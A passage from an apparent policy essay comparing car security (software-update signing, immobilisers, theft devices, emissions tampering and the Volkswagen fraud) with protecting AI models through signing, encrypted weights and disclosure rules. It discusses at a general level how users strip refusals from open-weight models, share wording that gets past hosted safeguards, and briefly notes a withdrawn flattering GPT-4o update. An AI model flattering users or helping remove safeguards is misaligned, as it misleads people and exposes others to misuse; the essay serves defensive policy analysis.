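2. The Director compares the list with its database, works out which images are compatible, and signs an instruction that names the ECU for each one.
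3. The Primary checks the signatures, version numbers and expiry dates of the Director's information, and then those of the Image repository.
4. It confirms that both repositories give the same size and hash for every image.
5. It downloads the images, checks their hashes and passes them to the other ECUs, known as Secondaries, which make checks of their own before installing anything.
6. Each ECU reports what it has installed.

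A valid signature doesn't prevent a rollback attack, in which someone makes a car install an old version with a known flaw. The old version is genuine, and the manufacturer did sign it. Uptane therefore has the car compare numbers as well as signatures:

new version number ≥ last accepted version number

current time < expiry time

The first condition rejects old information. The second stops an attacker from hiding newer updates by endlessly resending the latest information the car has received. The second condition depends on the time, so the car needs a reliable clock. Uptane's deployment guidance advises against taking the time from civilian GPS, because attackers commonly forge its signals.

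Images can also carry a release counter, which must not go down. The counter must match in both repositories, so it can stop a rollback even when an intruder controls the Director. The 2019 survey cites two papers that found early versions of Uptane vulnerable to rollback because cars did not verify enough during installation. The current standard recommends the release counter but does not require it.

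Some ECUs are too slow or have too little memory for all these checks. A Secondary may instead perform partial verification, in which it checks only the Director's Targets information and the time. This lets very simple components receive updates, but removes the protection of having two repositories.

### What a thief can do with a stolen key

Suppose a thief breaks into a carmaker's Director server and copies all its online signing keys. The cars have a central computer that performs full verification and a seat controller that performs only partial verification.

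The thief can't put malicious software on the central computer, because the computer would check the thief's instruction against the Image repository, find no matching image signed with the offline keys, and stop. The thief could still choose among genuine images. Release counters would block old images, and hardware identifiers would block images made for other components, but both protections are optional. Without them, the thief might be able to reinstall a flawed version. The thief could also withhold updates until the carmaker noticed.

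The seat controller has no second source to check an update against. According to Uptane, someone with the Director's Targets key could make such an ECU install malicious software if they could also send messages on the car's internal network. Sending those messages would take a further break-in, because the Primary's own checks normally block malicious software.

| Keys stolen | Central computer | Seat controller |
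|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | Genuine software only, or no updates | Malicious software, with access to the car's network |
| Enough of the seat supplier's offline keys | Nothing without the Director | Nothing without the Director |
| Both | Still no malicious software, because the supplier may sign only for seats | Malicious software |

The carmaker can recover by publishing new Root information that replaces the stolen keys. The change needs enough signatures from the old Root keys as well as the new ones, so the thief can't use the same procedure to lock the carmaker out. But the seat controller doesn't normally read Root information. The carmaker would have to send it a new image containing the new keys, or already have equipped it to make an extra check.

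The Uptane standard assumes that no attacker controls both repositories, or both the Primary and a Secondary ECU in the same car. It also excludes malware signed by a trusted supplier and manual tampering with an ECU outside the vehicle, so it doesn't address owners who remove an ECU and modify it.

### Adoption and formal analysis

Uptane's own account of its adoption refers to several unnamed major carmakers and millions of vehicles. It names Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that many manufacturers support, and commercial update services from HERE Technologies and Airbiquity. It also mentions a client whose makers removed the Uptane checks for customers who found them too complex. Using software based on Uptane therefore does not guarantee that a car performs all the checks.

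Several teams have analysed Uptane's design mathematically. They describe the protocol and the attacker's abilities in a formal language, and a program then searches for a sequence of messages that breaks a security requirement. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues turned the sequences they found into tests on real hardware. Uptane's defences worked, but some attacks became feasible when an implementation left out checks such as those on expiry dates. In the same year Boureanu modelled version 2.0, assuming attackers had taken over particular ECUs or repositories, and found several flaws. In 2024 Lorch and colleagues rediscovered all five known vulnerabilities and found six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged.

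Specialists had examined the design for years before researchers found eleven vulnerabilities in it. The researchers could find them because the standard is public, and could report them before an attacker used them. A proprietary update system may have just as many vulnerabilities that nobody outside the company has looked for.

Hagen and colleagues wrote down the security requirements for UniSUF, an update system whose designers include a researcher at Volvo Cars. They used the program ProVerif to check that the design meets all but one of these requirements when an attacker can read, change and inject any message. For the remaining requirement, that every update eventually finishes, they argued from the design instead of proving it mechanically. The proofs also assume that the car starts with a genuine root certificate, which is reasonable if the attacker is remote but not if the attacker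 can open the unit and replace the certificate.

### Signed models

Somebody may alter an AI model on its way from a public repository to a user, just as somebody may alter a software update on its way to a car. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 to address this risk.

A large model usually consists of many files, so the software calculates a hash for each and lists them in a manifest:

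M = { (name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), … }

The developer signs M. A user who later recalculates the hashes will notice if anyone has changed a weight, replaced a file or left one out.

Developers can sign models with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. The service records the signature in a public log. Attackers have no long-lived secret key to steal, and a developer who watches the log can spot signatures that somebody else made in its name. But someone who takes over the developer's account could still sign a forged model.

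The user also has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can sign an altered model under a different name, and the signature will be valid, so the user will notice the problem only if they check that the name belongs to the original developer. A signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, since a developer can sign a dangerous model.

Compared with Uptane, model signing offers little protection against old versions. If a developer replaces a model because of a serious flaw, the signature on the flawed version remains valid. A company could write software that accepts only recent versions, but the signature itself doesn't make a user's computer reject old ones.

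The greatest difference from a car is that the user of an ordinary computer decides whether to check a model's signature. A car with secure boot checks its software's signature whether or not the owner wants it to. If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its refusals, the altered files no longer match the developer's signature, but the computer still runs them. Signing therefore protects users from forged models, but it can't protect other people from users who alter a model themselves.

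Chipmakers could build AI chips that run only signed models. But these chips would also block researchers and small companies who adapt models for good purposes, unless someone approved their versions or let them sign their own. If everyone could sign their own, people who strip safeguards could too. Older chips without the lock would also remain in use for years.

### Encrypted weights and confidential computing

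A developer can also encrypt the weights so that only particular hardware can decrypt them. A customer can then run the model on its own premises but can't read the weights, so it can fine-tune them only in ways the developer permits.

Confidential computing supplies the hardware for this. A processor sets aside a protected area whose contents are encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read them. Intel and AMD build such protection into server processors, and Nvidia has offered it in AI chips since its H100. The weights reach the protected area in four steps:

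1. The chip calculates a hash of the software loaded into the protected area.
2. It signs a report containing the hash, using a secret key that the manufacturer has tied to that chip. This is called attestation.
3. The developer's server checks that the report comes from a genuine chip running approved software.
4. If so, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can use.

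Secure boot uses a key in hardware to make a machine refuse unapproved software. Attestation also depends on a hardware key, but it lets the machine run any software and withholds the model's weights unless the machine is running approved software. This suits a model that a developer wants to license without publishing. It can't be added to an open-weight model later, because anyone who has the readable weights can ignore the encrypted version.

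### Physical possession

Both kinds of hardware lock have failed against researchers with physical access to the hardware. In 2023 a team from the Technical University of Berlin, with the independent researcher Oleg Drokin, gained full control of the entertainment computer in recent Tesla cars by attacking its AMD processor with inexpensive equipment. They could run their own software, switch on heated seats that the owner had not paid for, and extract the secret key that identified the car to Tesla's network. They concluded that Tesla could not fix the weakness with an update because it was in the processor.

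Tesla replied that the heated-seat demonstration relied on old software. In newer versions, a separate computer in the car accepts that setting only if Tesla has signed it. The researchers could still break the lock on the entertainment computer, but this no longer unlocked the seats because that computer no longer made the decision.

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential-computing features of current Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys used for attestation. They could then forge reports that software was running in a protected area, and could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips too. A developer's server that relied on a forged report would send the decryption key for its model weights to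 a machine that could copy the weights.

Intel and AMD responded that the technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix. This position is defensible if the processors sit in a data centre where cameras, locked cages and contracts keep strangers away. It is less helpful to a developer who wants to put a model on a customer's premises, because the customer then has physical access.

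Breaking a lock also harms the maker more when the lock protects model weights, because one extracted copy can be duplicated for anyone. The Tesla researchers had to work on the hardware of each car they wanted to control, and the key they extracted identified only that car. A carmaker can tolerate a few owners unlocking heated seats without paying, but an AI developer would need the lock to hold on every machine that receives the weights.

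### Recalls and downloaded weights

At the time of the Jeep recall, recalls depended on owners or dealers to install the repair. Wireless updates are quicker, but they still don't reach every car. The Uptane standard warns that vehicles can stay offline for long periods and miss updates, and that mobile data plans may limit what a car can download. But the manufacturer usually knows which cars need the repair, and the owner of a defective car has good reason to want it.

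A provider that hosts its model can replace it more easily, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Every customer gets the replacement with their next request, and those who preferred the old version have no copy to return to.

No one can recall downloaded weights in this way. If a developer publishes a safer version, users who hear about it and want the correction can switch, but anyone who prefers the old file can keep it. A car can block the reinstallation of a flawed version because it stores the last version number and its software rejects anything older. A model file is only data, so a user who controls the computer can remove any program that checks the file's version or expiry date.

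Hardware-bound weights could give developers back some control over a model after release. A developer might issue decryption keys that expire after, say, a month, and stop renewing them when it finds a serious flaw. Customers would have to accept that the developer could switch off a model they depended on, and there would still be some risk that a customer breaks the hardware lock and keeps the weights. For a very capable model that a developer is unwilling to publish openly, this may still be better than giving customers a readable copy.

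## Engine immobilisers and the effect of a security mandate on theft

A lock that experts can break may still stop most thieves. Car theft provides unusually good evidence of this because the European Union made engine immobilisers, a kind of electronic lock, compulsory for new cars in 1998, while the United States left the choice to manufacturers.

### How an immobiliser works

Immobilisers were a response to hot-wiring, in which a thief bypasses the ignition lock and starts the engine with no key at all.

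In the usual modern design, the key contains a small radio chip that holds a secret number, and the car can check whether the chip knows it. When the driver turns the key, the car sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip replies with

response = F(secret number, challenge)

where F is a cipher, a calculation that should be infeasible to reproduce without the secret number. The car does the same calculation and lets the engine start only if the two results match. The challenge changes every time, so an old response is useless to a thief.

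Manufacturers introduced immobilisers around 1990, mostly on expensive cars. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) reports that the EU adopted its requirement in November 1995 and applied it to all new passenger cars from October 1998. Australia followed in 2001 and Canada in 2007, and parts of both countries extended the rule to cars already on the road. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. Immobilisers spread slowly in the United States, where about a third of cars had one twenty years after the device appeared, compared with almost 90 percent in the Netherlands.

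### The effect of the EU mandate

Newer cars differ from older ones in many ways besides the immobiliser, so simply comparing their theft rates would be misleading. Because different models received the device as standard in different years between 1995 and 1998, Van Ours and Vollaard could compare cars of the same age, in the same year, with and without it.

The Dutch vehicle authority gave them records of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008. They selected 24 models from across the market and divided them into 3,597 groups, each containing cars of one model and age in one calendar year. They then estimated

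ln(y) = β · I + year + age + model + year of manufacture + ε

Here y is the theft rate in a group and I is the share of its cars with a standard immobiliser. The next four terms remove differences unrelated to the device, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures the effect of the immobiliser on the logarithm of the theft rate, and e^β − 1 expresses that effect as a percentage change in the theft rate.

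| Cars | β | Change in theft rate |
|---|---|---|
| With an immobiliser, compared with cars without one | −0.72 | −51% |
| With an immobiliser, after allowing for thefts that moved to older cars | −0.46 | −37% |
| Older cars without one, once protected cars were on sale | +0.26 | +30% |

Van Ours and Vollaard read the coefficients directly as percentages and report reductions of 72 and 46 percent, but this shortcut is accurate only for small coefficients. The version published in the *Economic Journal*, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), reports a net reduction of 40 percent, close to the converted figure.

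Some thieves evidently moved to older cars, which they could recognise from the licence plate or the shape of the model. The estimate of this shift is imprecise, but it matters for how quickly a mandate works. If half of all cars have the device and all would otherwise face the same risk, the figures in the table imply an overall theft rate of

0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 1.30 ≈ 0.96

times the original, a fall of only about 4 percent. The full benefit comes when almost every car has an immobiliser, and replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles instead.

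The immobiliser worked best on cheap cars. It roughly halved theft of the two smallest classes and reduced theft of compact and mid-size cars by a little over a quarter. The estimated reduction for executive cars was 15 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The likely explanation, according to police investigators, is that people who stole cheap cars for a joyride or a lift home gave up easily, while professionals who wanted expensive cars to sell found other ways, such as stealing keys from homes and restaurants or taking the car away on a truck.

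An immobiliser cost no more than about €50 per car. By the 2016 estimate, manufacturers had to fit 34 of them to prevent one theft, so each prevented theft cost at most about €1,700. The studies that van Ours and Vollaard cite put the social cost of a vehicle theft at between €5,000 and €12,000, so the mandate was a good investment even though it did little to protect the cars that professional thieves wanted most.

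### Hyundai and Kia in the United States

Hyundai and Kia left this protection out of many cars they sold in the United States. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an American research body that analyses insurance claims, found that immobilisers were standard on only 26 percent of the two companies' 2015 model lines, compared with 96 percent for all other manufacturers combined (*Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses*, 2024). The companies fitted immobilisers to the same models in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

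For years this made little difference. Before 2020, Hyundai and Kia cars had theft claim rates close to the national average of under three claims a year per 1,000 insured vehicles. Then thieves posted videos on social media showing how easily they could start the cars, and challenged others to do the same. The weakness was the same as before, but many more people now knew about it. In Los Angeles, thefts of the two makes rose by about 85 percent in 2022. Among the most vulnerable cars nationwide, the claim rate exceeded 37 per 1,000 in some months.

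In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software upgrade. An upgraded car starts only with a key in the ignition, provided that the driver has locked the doors with the key fob, and a window sticker warns thieves of the change. HLDI compared upgraded cars with eligible cars that had not received the upgrade:

| Claims on upgraded cars, compared with the rest | 2023 data | 2023 and 2024 data |
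|---|---|---|
| All theft claims | −53% | −46% |
| Theft of the whole vehicle | −64% | −52% |
| Vandalism | +61% | +50% |

Vandalism probably increased because thieves damaged upgraded cars while breaking in, then failed to start them. HLDI adjusted for the model, the location and the driver's age, among other things. It could not adjust for how careful the owners were, and people who take a car to a dealer for an upgrade may also park it more safely. The upgrade may therefore have reduced theft by somewhat less than the table suggests.

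HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) found that theft also declined among cars without the upgrade, which narrowed the gap. By December 2024 the claim rate for eligible cars of both makes had fallen by about 70 percent from its peak but was still at least three times the national average. HLDI suggests that thieves had become less interested in Hyundais and Kias generally. In the Netherlands, by contrast, protecting some cars had increased theft of the others.

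Fitting a €50 immobiliser at the factory would have been much simpler than upgrading cars after sale. Owners were slow to install the upgrade, and by the end of 2024 Hyundai had upgraded 41 percent of the eligible cars in HLDI's data. American states also alleged that thieves could easily bypass the software and had done so. In December 2025 a coalition of 36 attorneys general announced a settlement, subject to court approval, in which the companies agreed to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States and to offer owners a free metal reinforcement for the ignition lock.

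### Weak ciphers and the Megamos injunction

Immobilisers remained about equally effective for at least ten years after they became standard, according to van Ours and Vollaard. But thieves eventually learned to interfere with the engine's electronics, and academic researchers found that many of the immobilisers' ciphers were weak.

In a set of slides, Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham lists three main immobiliser chips of 2012 to 2015 (Garcia, 2018). The Texas Instruments chip used a 40-bit secret number, and researchers published an attack on it in 2005. The NXP chip used a 48-bit number, and an attack followed in 2012. The third, Megamos Crypto, used 96 bits. A b-bit secret has 2ᵇ possible values, or about a trillion for 40 bits and 8 × 10²⁸ for 96, so an attacker could not feasibly try every Megamos key. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult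 and Garcia, 2015) nevertheless describes three practical attacks that recover the secret. They worked because both the cipher and the way carmakers had configured it were flawed. The manufacturers had kept the design confidential, so experts who might have noticed the flaws earlier could not examine it.

Garcia and two colleagues at Radboud University, Roel Verdult and Barış Ege, had planned to publish this work in August 2013. They had told the chip's manufacturer about the problem in 2012 and Volkswagen in May 2013, according to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*. Volkswagen went to the High Court in London to stop them publishing the paper unedited. On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial. The paper would have disclosed the chip's secret algorithm, according to York University's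 *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*.

The injunction covered the researchers, their institutions and anyone who helped them publish. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2013) contained only a notice of the injunction and a hash of the finished paper. The hash revealed none of the text but would let the researchers prove later what they had written. They presented the paper on 12 August 2015, two years late.

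It is hard to know whether the delay prevented any thefts. Volkswagen had a reasonable concern, since many owners depended on the chip and a carmaker can't quickly replace the keys of cars already sold. But the researchers said they had found the algorithm in a program available on the internet since 2009. A court order against three academics could not remove that program or stop a criminal from studying it.

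### Electronic theft and a ban on devices

Thieves can now buy electronic equipment for stealing cars, including signal jammers, relays and devices that imitate a key. A jammer can cost as little as £250, and police forces said thieves used such devices in four out of ten vehicle thefts, according to GB News' *New driving laws will crack down on keyless car thefts*. Visavadia's *Motorists face five years in prison for breaking new driving laws* (2026) reports that London's police put the figure for the capital at about 60 percent. It also reports that thieves steal about 370 vehicles a day. Organised gangs account for most British vehicle thefts, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026). Still, the overall number of thefts has fallen over the long term, according to NFDA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 strengthens UK vehicle security*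 (2026). This pattern is consistent with the Dutch finding that immobilisers deter casual thieves much more than professionals.

Britain has responded by outlawing the equipment. Until 2026, police could act against someone who used a jammer or relay to steal a car, but owning one was legal, as Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* explains. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) describes two new offences that cover possessing, importing, making, adapting and supplying such devices. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

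Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a defendant has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Some reports overstate this burden by saying that suspects must prove their innocence. Legitimate purposes include approved security testing, according to NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*. Some researchers could be unsure whether the defence covers them, because testing a company's security without an invitation is common in the field, according to a post on the Megamos case by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013).

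NVCRP and Auto Express both wrote as if the ban already applied, but in July 2026 the official text still marked the section on the defence as not in force. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a guide by the law firm DWF, also lists the measures on vehicle theft devices among those awaiting a start date. It is therefore too early to look for an effect on theft.

### Attacks on one car and attacks on every copy

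A simple formula shows why immobilisers could work for so long despite their flaws. If somebody develops an attack at cost D, and people then use it N times, the average cost of each use is

D / N + u

where u is the effort and risk that each further use involves. A car thief has to find a suitable car, stand beside it, drive it away and perhaps sell it, and may go to prison. Publishing an attack on an immobiliser spreads D over many thieves, but each of them still has to pay u for every car.

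For an open-weight model, u is much smaller, because most users only have to download and run weights that somebody else has altered. Suppose removing the safeguards costs $10,000 and 10,000 people use the result, so each person's share is $1. A defence that made removal a hundred times more expensive would raise that share to only $100. Casual misusers, like the casual thieves an immobiliser deters, don't need to attack the model themselves.

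The contrast is weaker where the knowledge needed for car theft spreads as easily as a file. The Hyundai and Kia videos reduced D almost to nothing, and u was already low because the cars were easy to start. Teenagers with no technical training could then steal cars that had previously taken some experience to steal. Theft devices have a similar effect, because the buyer pays for someone else's expertise. But someone who has watched a video still has to steal a car, and its owner usually notices and calls the police, whereas nobody may notice when someone runs an altered model at home.

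Running a model also requires enough memory to hold its weights. These normally take two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes and one with 70 billion needs about 140, far more than most home computers have. A user can rent a larger machine or store the weights less precisely, but either option takes some money or skill. Turning the model's answers into a harmful act may also require materials, equipment and practice. These obstacles are probably greatest for the largest models and the most ambitious attacks. They do little to prevent harms that consist only of text or images, such as fraudulent messages.

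A hosted model is more like a car with an immobiliser. Misusers can share wording that gets past its safeguards, much as thieves shared videos, but each misuser still needs an account. The provider can also block the wording for everyone at once, whereas Hyundai had to wait for owners to bring in their cars.

Displacement, where attackers switch to unprotected targets, is also likely to be a bigger problem for AI. Dutch thieves had to find an unprotected car, and these gradually became rarer as old cars were scrapped. Someone who wants an unprotected model can switch to another developer's with a single download, and old weights don't wear out. They do become outdated, so a requirement on all new models could still reduce the risk from the most capable ones, but only if it covered nearly every developer who publishes weights.

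### Secrecy about weaknesses in AI safeguards

The Megamos case raises the question of whether people who find a way past an AI model's safeguards should publish it. The argument for secrecy is in one respect stronger than it was for cars, because a thief who reads about an attack on an immobiliser still has physical work to do, while someone with working code for an attack on a model may have almost none. With open weights, publication could also expose a permanent weakness.

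On the other hand, anyone with the weights can search for weaknesses in private, and keeping a weakness secret helps only until someone else finds it. Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment. Without published outside tests, regulators and other companies might have continued to rely on safeguards such as TAR. Garcia makes the same complaint about car security, which he calls a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Owners can sometimes use published findings too. Verdult and Garcia ended their article with precautions that knowledgeable drivers could take themselves.

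Researchers could avoid much of this conflict by separating the result from the method. They could immediately publish that a safeguard fails, what resources the attack requires and how much harmful capability it restores, while giving the full details only to the developer and trusted reviewers. Reviewers need the details to check whether the claim is wrong or exaggerated. A hash like the one Verdult and colleagues posted would establish what the researchers had found and when.

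How long the details of an attack should stay private depends on whether anyone can use the time. The provider of a hosted model can repair it, so a fixed delay of some weeks or months protects users, and the deadline discourages the provider from putting off the repair. For weights already public, a delay can only give the developer time to strengthen the next model or decide against publishing it. If an attack restores a model's help with biological weapons, there may be good reason to withhold the working code indefinitely.

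## Removal of emissions controls by vehicle owners

Car owners rarely want to remove an immobiliser, because it protects their own property. But some remove emissions controls, because these protect other people from the exhaust while the owner pays for their upkeep. Similarly, some users prefer AI models without safeguards.

### What emissions controls do and why owners remove them

A diesel engine produces soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and contribute to smog. Modern vehicles use several systems to reduce these emissions. Exhaust gas recirculation sends part of the exhaust back through the engine so that less NOx forms. A particulate filter traps soot, and the engine periodically burns extra fuel to clean the filter. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) injects a urea solution into the exhaust, which converts NOx into nitrogen and water. Onboard diagnostics monitor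 these systems for faults and warn the driver. On some vehicles, they also limit the engine's power until the owner has the fault repaired.

In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says a modern diesel pickup emits 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, about a fiftieth of the standard level in the 1980s. Trucks tested with all their emissions controls removed emitted roughly eight to ten grams per mile, about as much as trucks did in the 1980s.

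Maintaining the controls can be expensive. Kontses and Samaras (2022), in *Tampering of Emission Controls and Countermeasures*, put the cost of urea solution at more than €2,000 a year for a lorry and a new particulate filter at more than €1,500. Their figures come from DIAS, an EU-funded project that studied tampering from 2019 to 2022. Avoiding repair costs was the motive that came up most often in DIAS's market study, *Cheating devices and testing matrix*. Other motives were saving on urea, avoiding time off the road, and getting more power or a louder exhaust.

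Power and fuel economy may matter more to American pickup owners than avoiding expensive repairs. EPA estimates that about half of the altered trucks were no more than three years old at the time, when few should have needed such repairs. These ages are approximate because EPA calculated them from the software's date of sale and the average model year of the trucks it fitted.

### The trade in tuning software and emulators

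Most tampering with modern vehicles involves reprogramming the electronic control unit (ECU) that runs the engine, so that the vehicle works without its emissions controls and gives no warning. Kontses and Samaras report prices from €200 for reprogramming. An emulator, a device that sends the ECU false signals as if the controls still worked, can cost as little as €20. It is easier to install but less reliable, and an inspector may spot it. According to DIAS's *Final newsletter*, at least 100 companies worldwide sell kits for defeating selective catalytic reduction (SCR) alone.

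If a lorry uses €2,000 of urea solution a year, a €200 tampering job pays for itself in about five weeks. But when DIAS tested 42 commercial devices and services and five homemade devices, half of the devices and services still triggered a fault code, a warning light or a limit on the vehicle's performance. Kontses and Samaras say that tamperers need "some years" to find a reliable method for a new model. This delay is useful because new vehicles tend to cover more miles each year than older ones.

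### How EPA counted altered pickups

EPA based its figures on sales records from its investigations of companies that made or sold "delete" software, which lets a truck run with its emissions controls removed. It assumed that each sale meant one altered truck, because sellers generally lock the software to one vehicle at a time. EPA confirmed from the records that 352,109 large diesel pickups were altered from 2009 to 2019.

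Some of the records came from distributors that had made only part of a product's sales. EPA assumed that these records covered 25, 50 or 75 percent of the total, depending on how many other distributors it found, and scaled them up. For example, if EPA assumed that 1,000 recorded sales were 50 percent of the total, it counted 2,000 trucks. Scaling raised the estimate to 557,478 trucks, or about 15 percent of the pickups in this weight class originally built with such controls.

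More than a third of the total therefore depends on EPA's judgement about missing sales. The total also leaves out 12 products for which EPA had no sales data, as well as trucks whose owners changed the software but kept the hardware. EPA stresses that it was describing what its investigations had found, not estimating how common tampering is nationally.

EPA then estimated the extra pollution:

excess emissions = trucks × remaining miles × (emissions per mile when altered − emissions per mile when intact)

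Removing the controls added about 570,000 tons of NOx over the trucks' remaining lives, or roughly one ton per truck, which is equivalent to putting more than 9 million extra intact pickups on the roads. The newest group of trucks, which had SCR, accounted for most of this. Removing controls does more harm when the vehicle is cleaner to begin with. By EPA's figures, each altered truck in the newest group was equivalent to about 34 extra intact ones, while each truck from 2003 to 2006, with much simpler controls, was equivalent to only 0.3.

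### The DIAS estimate for Europe

DIAS estimated that owners had tampered with up to 10 percent of EU vehicles built to the Euro 5 and Euro 6 emissions standards. It based this estimate on roadside inspections and remote sensing, in which instruments measure the exhaust of passing traffic. This approach can detect tampering by any method, including homemade devices that don't appear in sales records. But a high remote-sensing reading can also come from a defect or a cold catalyst, so confirming the cause requires an inspection.

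DIAS used the share of altered vehicles and their extra emissions to calculate that tampering would add 3.7 million tonnes of NOx between 2022 and 2050, an increase of 20 percent, and cause 26,000 premature deaths. The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes these figures as the maximum benefit of anti-tampering rules, since the rules would have to eliminate all tampering to achieve it.

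DIAS also warned that tampering with just 1 percent of vehicles could raise the fleet's NOx emissions by 60 percent in 2040. If a share p of vehicles each emit r times as much as an intact one, the increase is

p × (r − 1)

For 1 percent of vehicles to raise fleet emissions by 60 percent, altered vehicles must emit on average 61 times as much as intact ones (r = 61). This is plausible for some vehicles, since EPA measured increases of 30 to 300 times in pickups. For recent European diesels, however, Kontses and Samaras say only that an altered vehicle emits more than ten times as much. At exactly ten times, fleet emissions would rise by 9 percent. The warning therefore depends heavily on how clean intact vehicles will be by 2040.

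### The Volkswagen fraud

Volkswagen's diesel cars left the factory with illegal software. The software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as a motionless steering wheel, and fully reduced NOx only during the test. The company installed it in millions of cars worldwide, about half a million of them in the United States, according to SEJ's *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*.

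After the fraud became public in 2015, the United States fined Volkswagen and made it repair the cars or buy them back. Europe was slower to remove such cars from its roads. In *The true scandal of Dieselgate is regulatory capture, T&E says*, the campaign group Transport & Environment criticised EU rules under which a carmaker needed approval for a car from only one country, and only that country's authority could withdraw the car.

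The EU has since introduced a new laboratory test, a test that measures NOx on real roads, and a right for interested third parties to test cars, according to the European Court of Auditors. Since September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has also required member states to check vehicles already on the market. It lets the European Commission run its own tests, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the exceptions that manufacturers relied on. According to the ICCT, a research organisation, the court ruled in July 2022 that a defeat device can't be justified if it operates for most of the year in normal driving.

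These changes improved new cars more than old ones. The auditors found that manufacturers had recalled more than 10 million vehicles, but the limited data suggested that the recalls had little effect on NOx emissions. Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary* estimates that up to 19.1 million vehicles in Europe probably still have defeat devices. The ICCT identified 150 models with extreme emissions, which account for about 13 million vehicles still on the road. The ICCT's figure is lower partly because it counts only the models with the most suspicious results, which justify an investigation but don't prove fraud.

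### American enforcement and the 2026 order

The US Clean Air Act prohibits tampering with emissions controls and also making, selling or installing parts that defeat them. EPA focuses its enforcement on manufacturers and sellers, commercial fleets, and garages that routinely remove controls. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each defeat device and for each act of tampering by an individual. A company that sold 10,000 devices could owe $48 million, while a case against a single owner might cost the government more than the penalty it recovered. EPA hoped that states would reduce demand for defeat devices by enforcing their own laws, many of which ban driving or selling a tampered vehicle.

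From fiscal year 2020 to 2023, EPA concluded 172 civil cases with penalties totalling $55.5 million, an average of about $320,000 each, according to DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026). It also completed 17 criminal cases, resulting in $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison. Large fleet owners were among those punished. *EPA Doubles Down on Prohibition of Emissions Defeat Devices* (Doyle, 2021) describes a case involving roughly 30 heavy trucks in which two related companies received fines of $2 million and $2.3 million and one defendant received a six-month prison sentence.

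On 21 January 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard diagnostic devices. *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the policy came from Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and also ended criminal investigations. Civil enforcement can continue "when appropriate". Two months earlier, President Trump had pardoned a Wyoming diesel tuner imprisoned for emissions violations.

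In the announcement that Guillén quotes, the department gave only general reasons: sound enforcement principles, efficient use of government resources, and avoiding "overcriminalization" of environmental law. DieselNet reported that it had given none. The reasons are more convincing for an owner who alters one truck than for a company that supplies thousands. The change reversed the approach of Trump's first administration, which had increased enforcement against defeat devices.

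Criminal cases were a small part of the total, so the order leaves most of the earlier enforcement possible. But fines may deter sellers less than the threat of prison, because a seller can treat a fine as a business expense. The order's effect will depend on whether EPA keeps bringing civil cases. DieselNet noted in January 2026 that the agency's page on the programme had no details of enforcement in 2024 and 2025.

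### Why DIAS rejected a fixed test

DIAS originally planned a test that every new vehicle would have to pass before approval. *Implementation of anti-tampering measures into the existing legislative framework* (Riemersma and Vermeulen, 2022) explains why the project gave up the idea. Each tampering product suits a particular vehicle model, so a test would need many variants. The market for these products also changed throughout the three years that DIAS monitored it. A fixed test would protect vehicles against the tampering methods known when it was written, but manufacturers would have little reason to protect against any others.

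Riemersma and Vermeulen proposed requirements that specify the result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. Before approval, the manufacturer would study the market for tampering devices, assess the risks and document its protections. The authority could demand a demonstration, with no procedure set in advance. After sale, the manufacturer would watch for new tampering methods and update its protections. Outsiders could submit evidence of tampering.

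The same objection applies to testing tamper-resistant AI models against a standard list of attacks. Letting testers vary the test would be more informative, although it would make results harder to compare between models.

Riemersma and Vermeulen also accept that no vehicle can be completely tamper-proof, and aim to make tampering unprofitable. For an owner, it pays when

S × T > C + q × F

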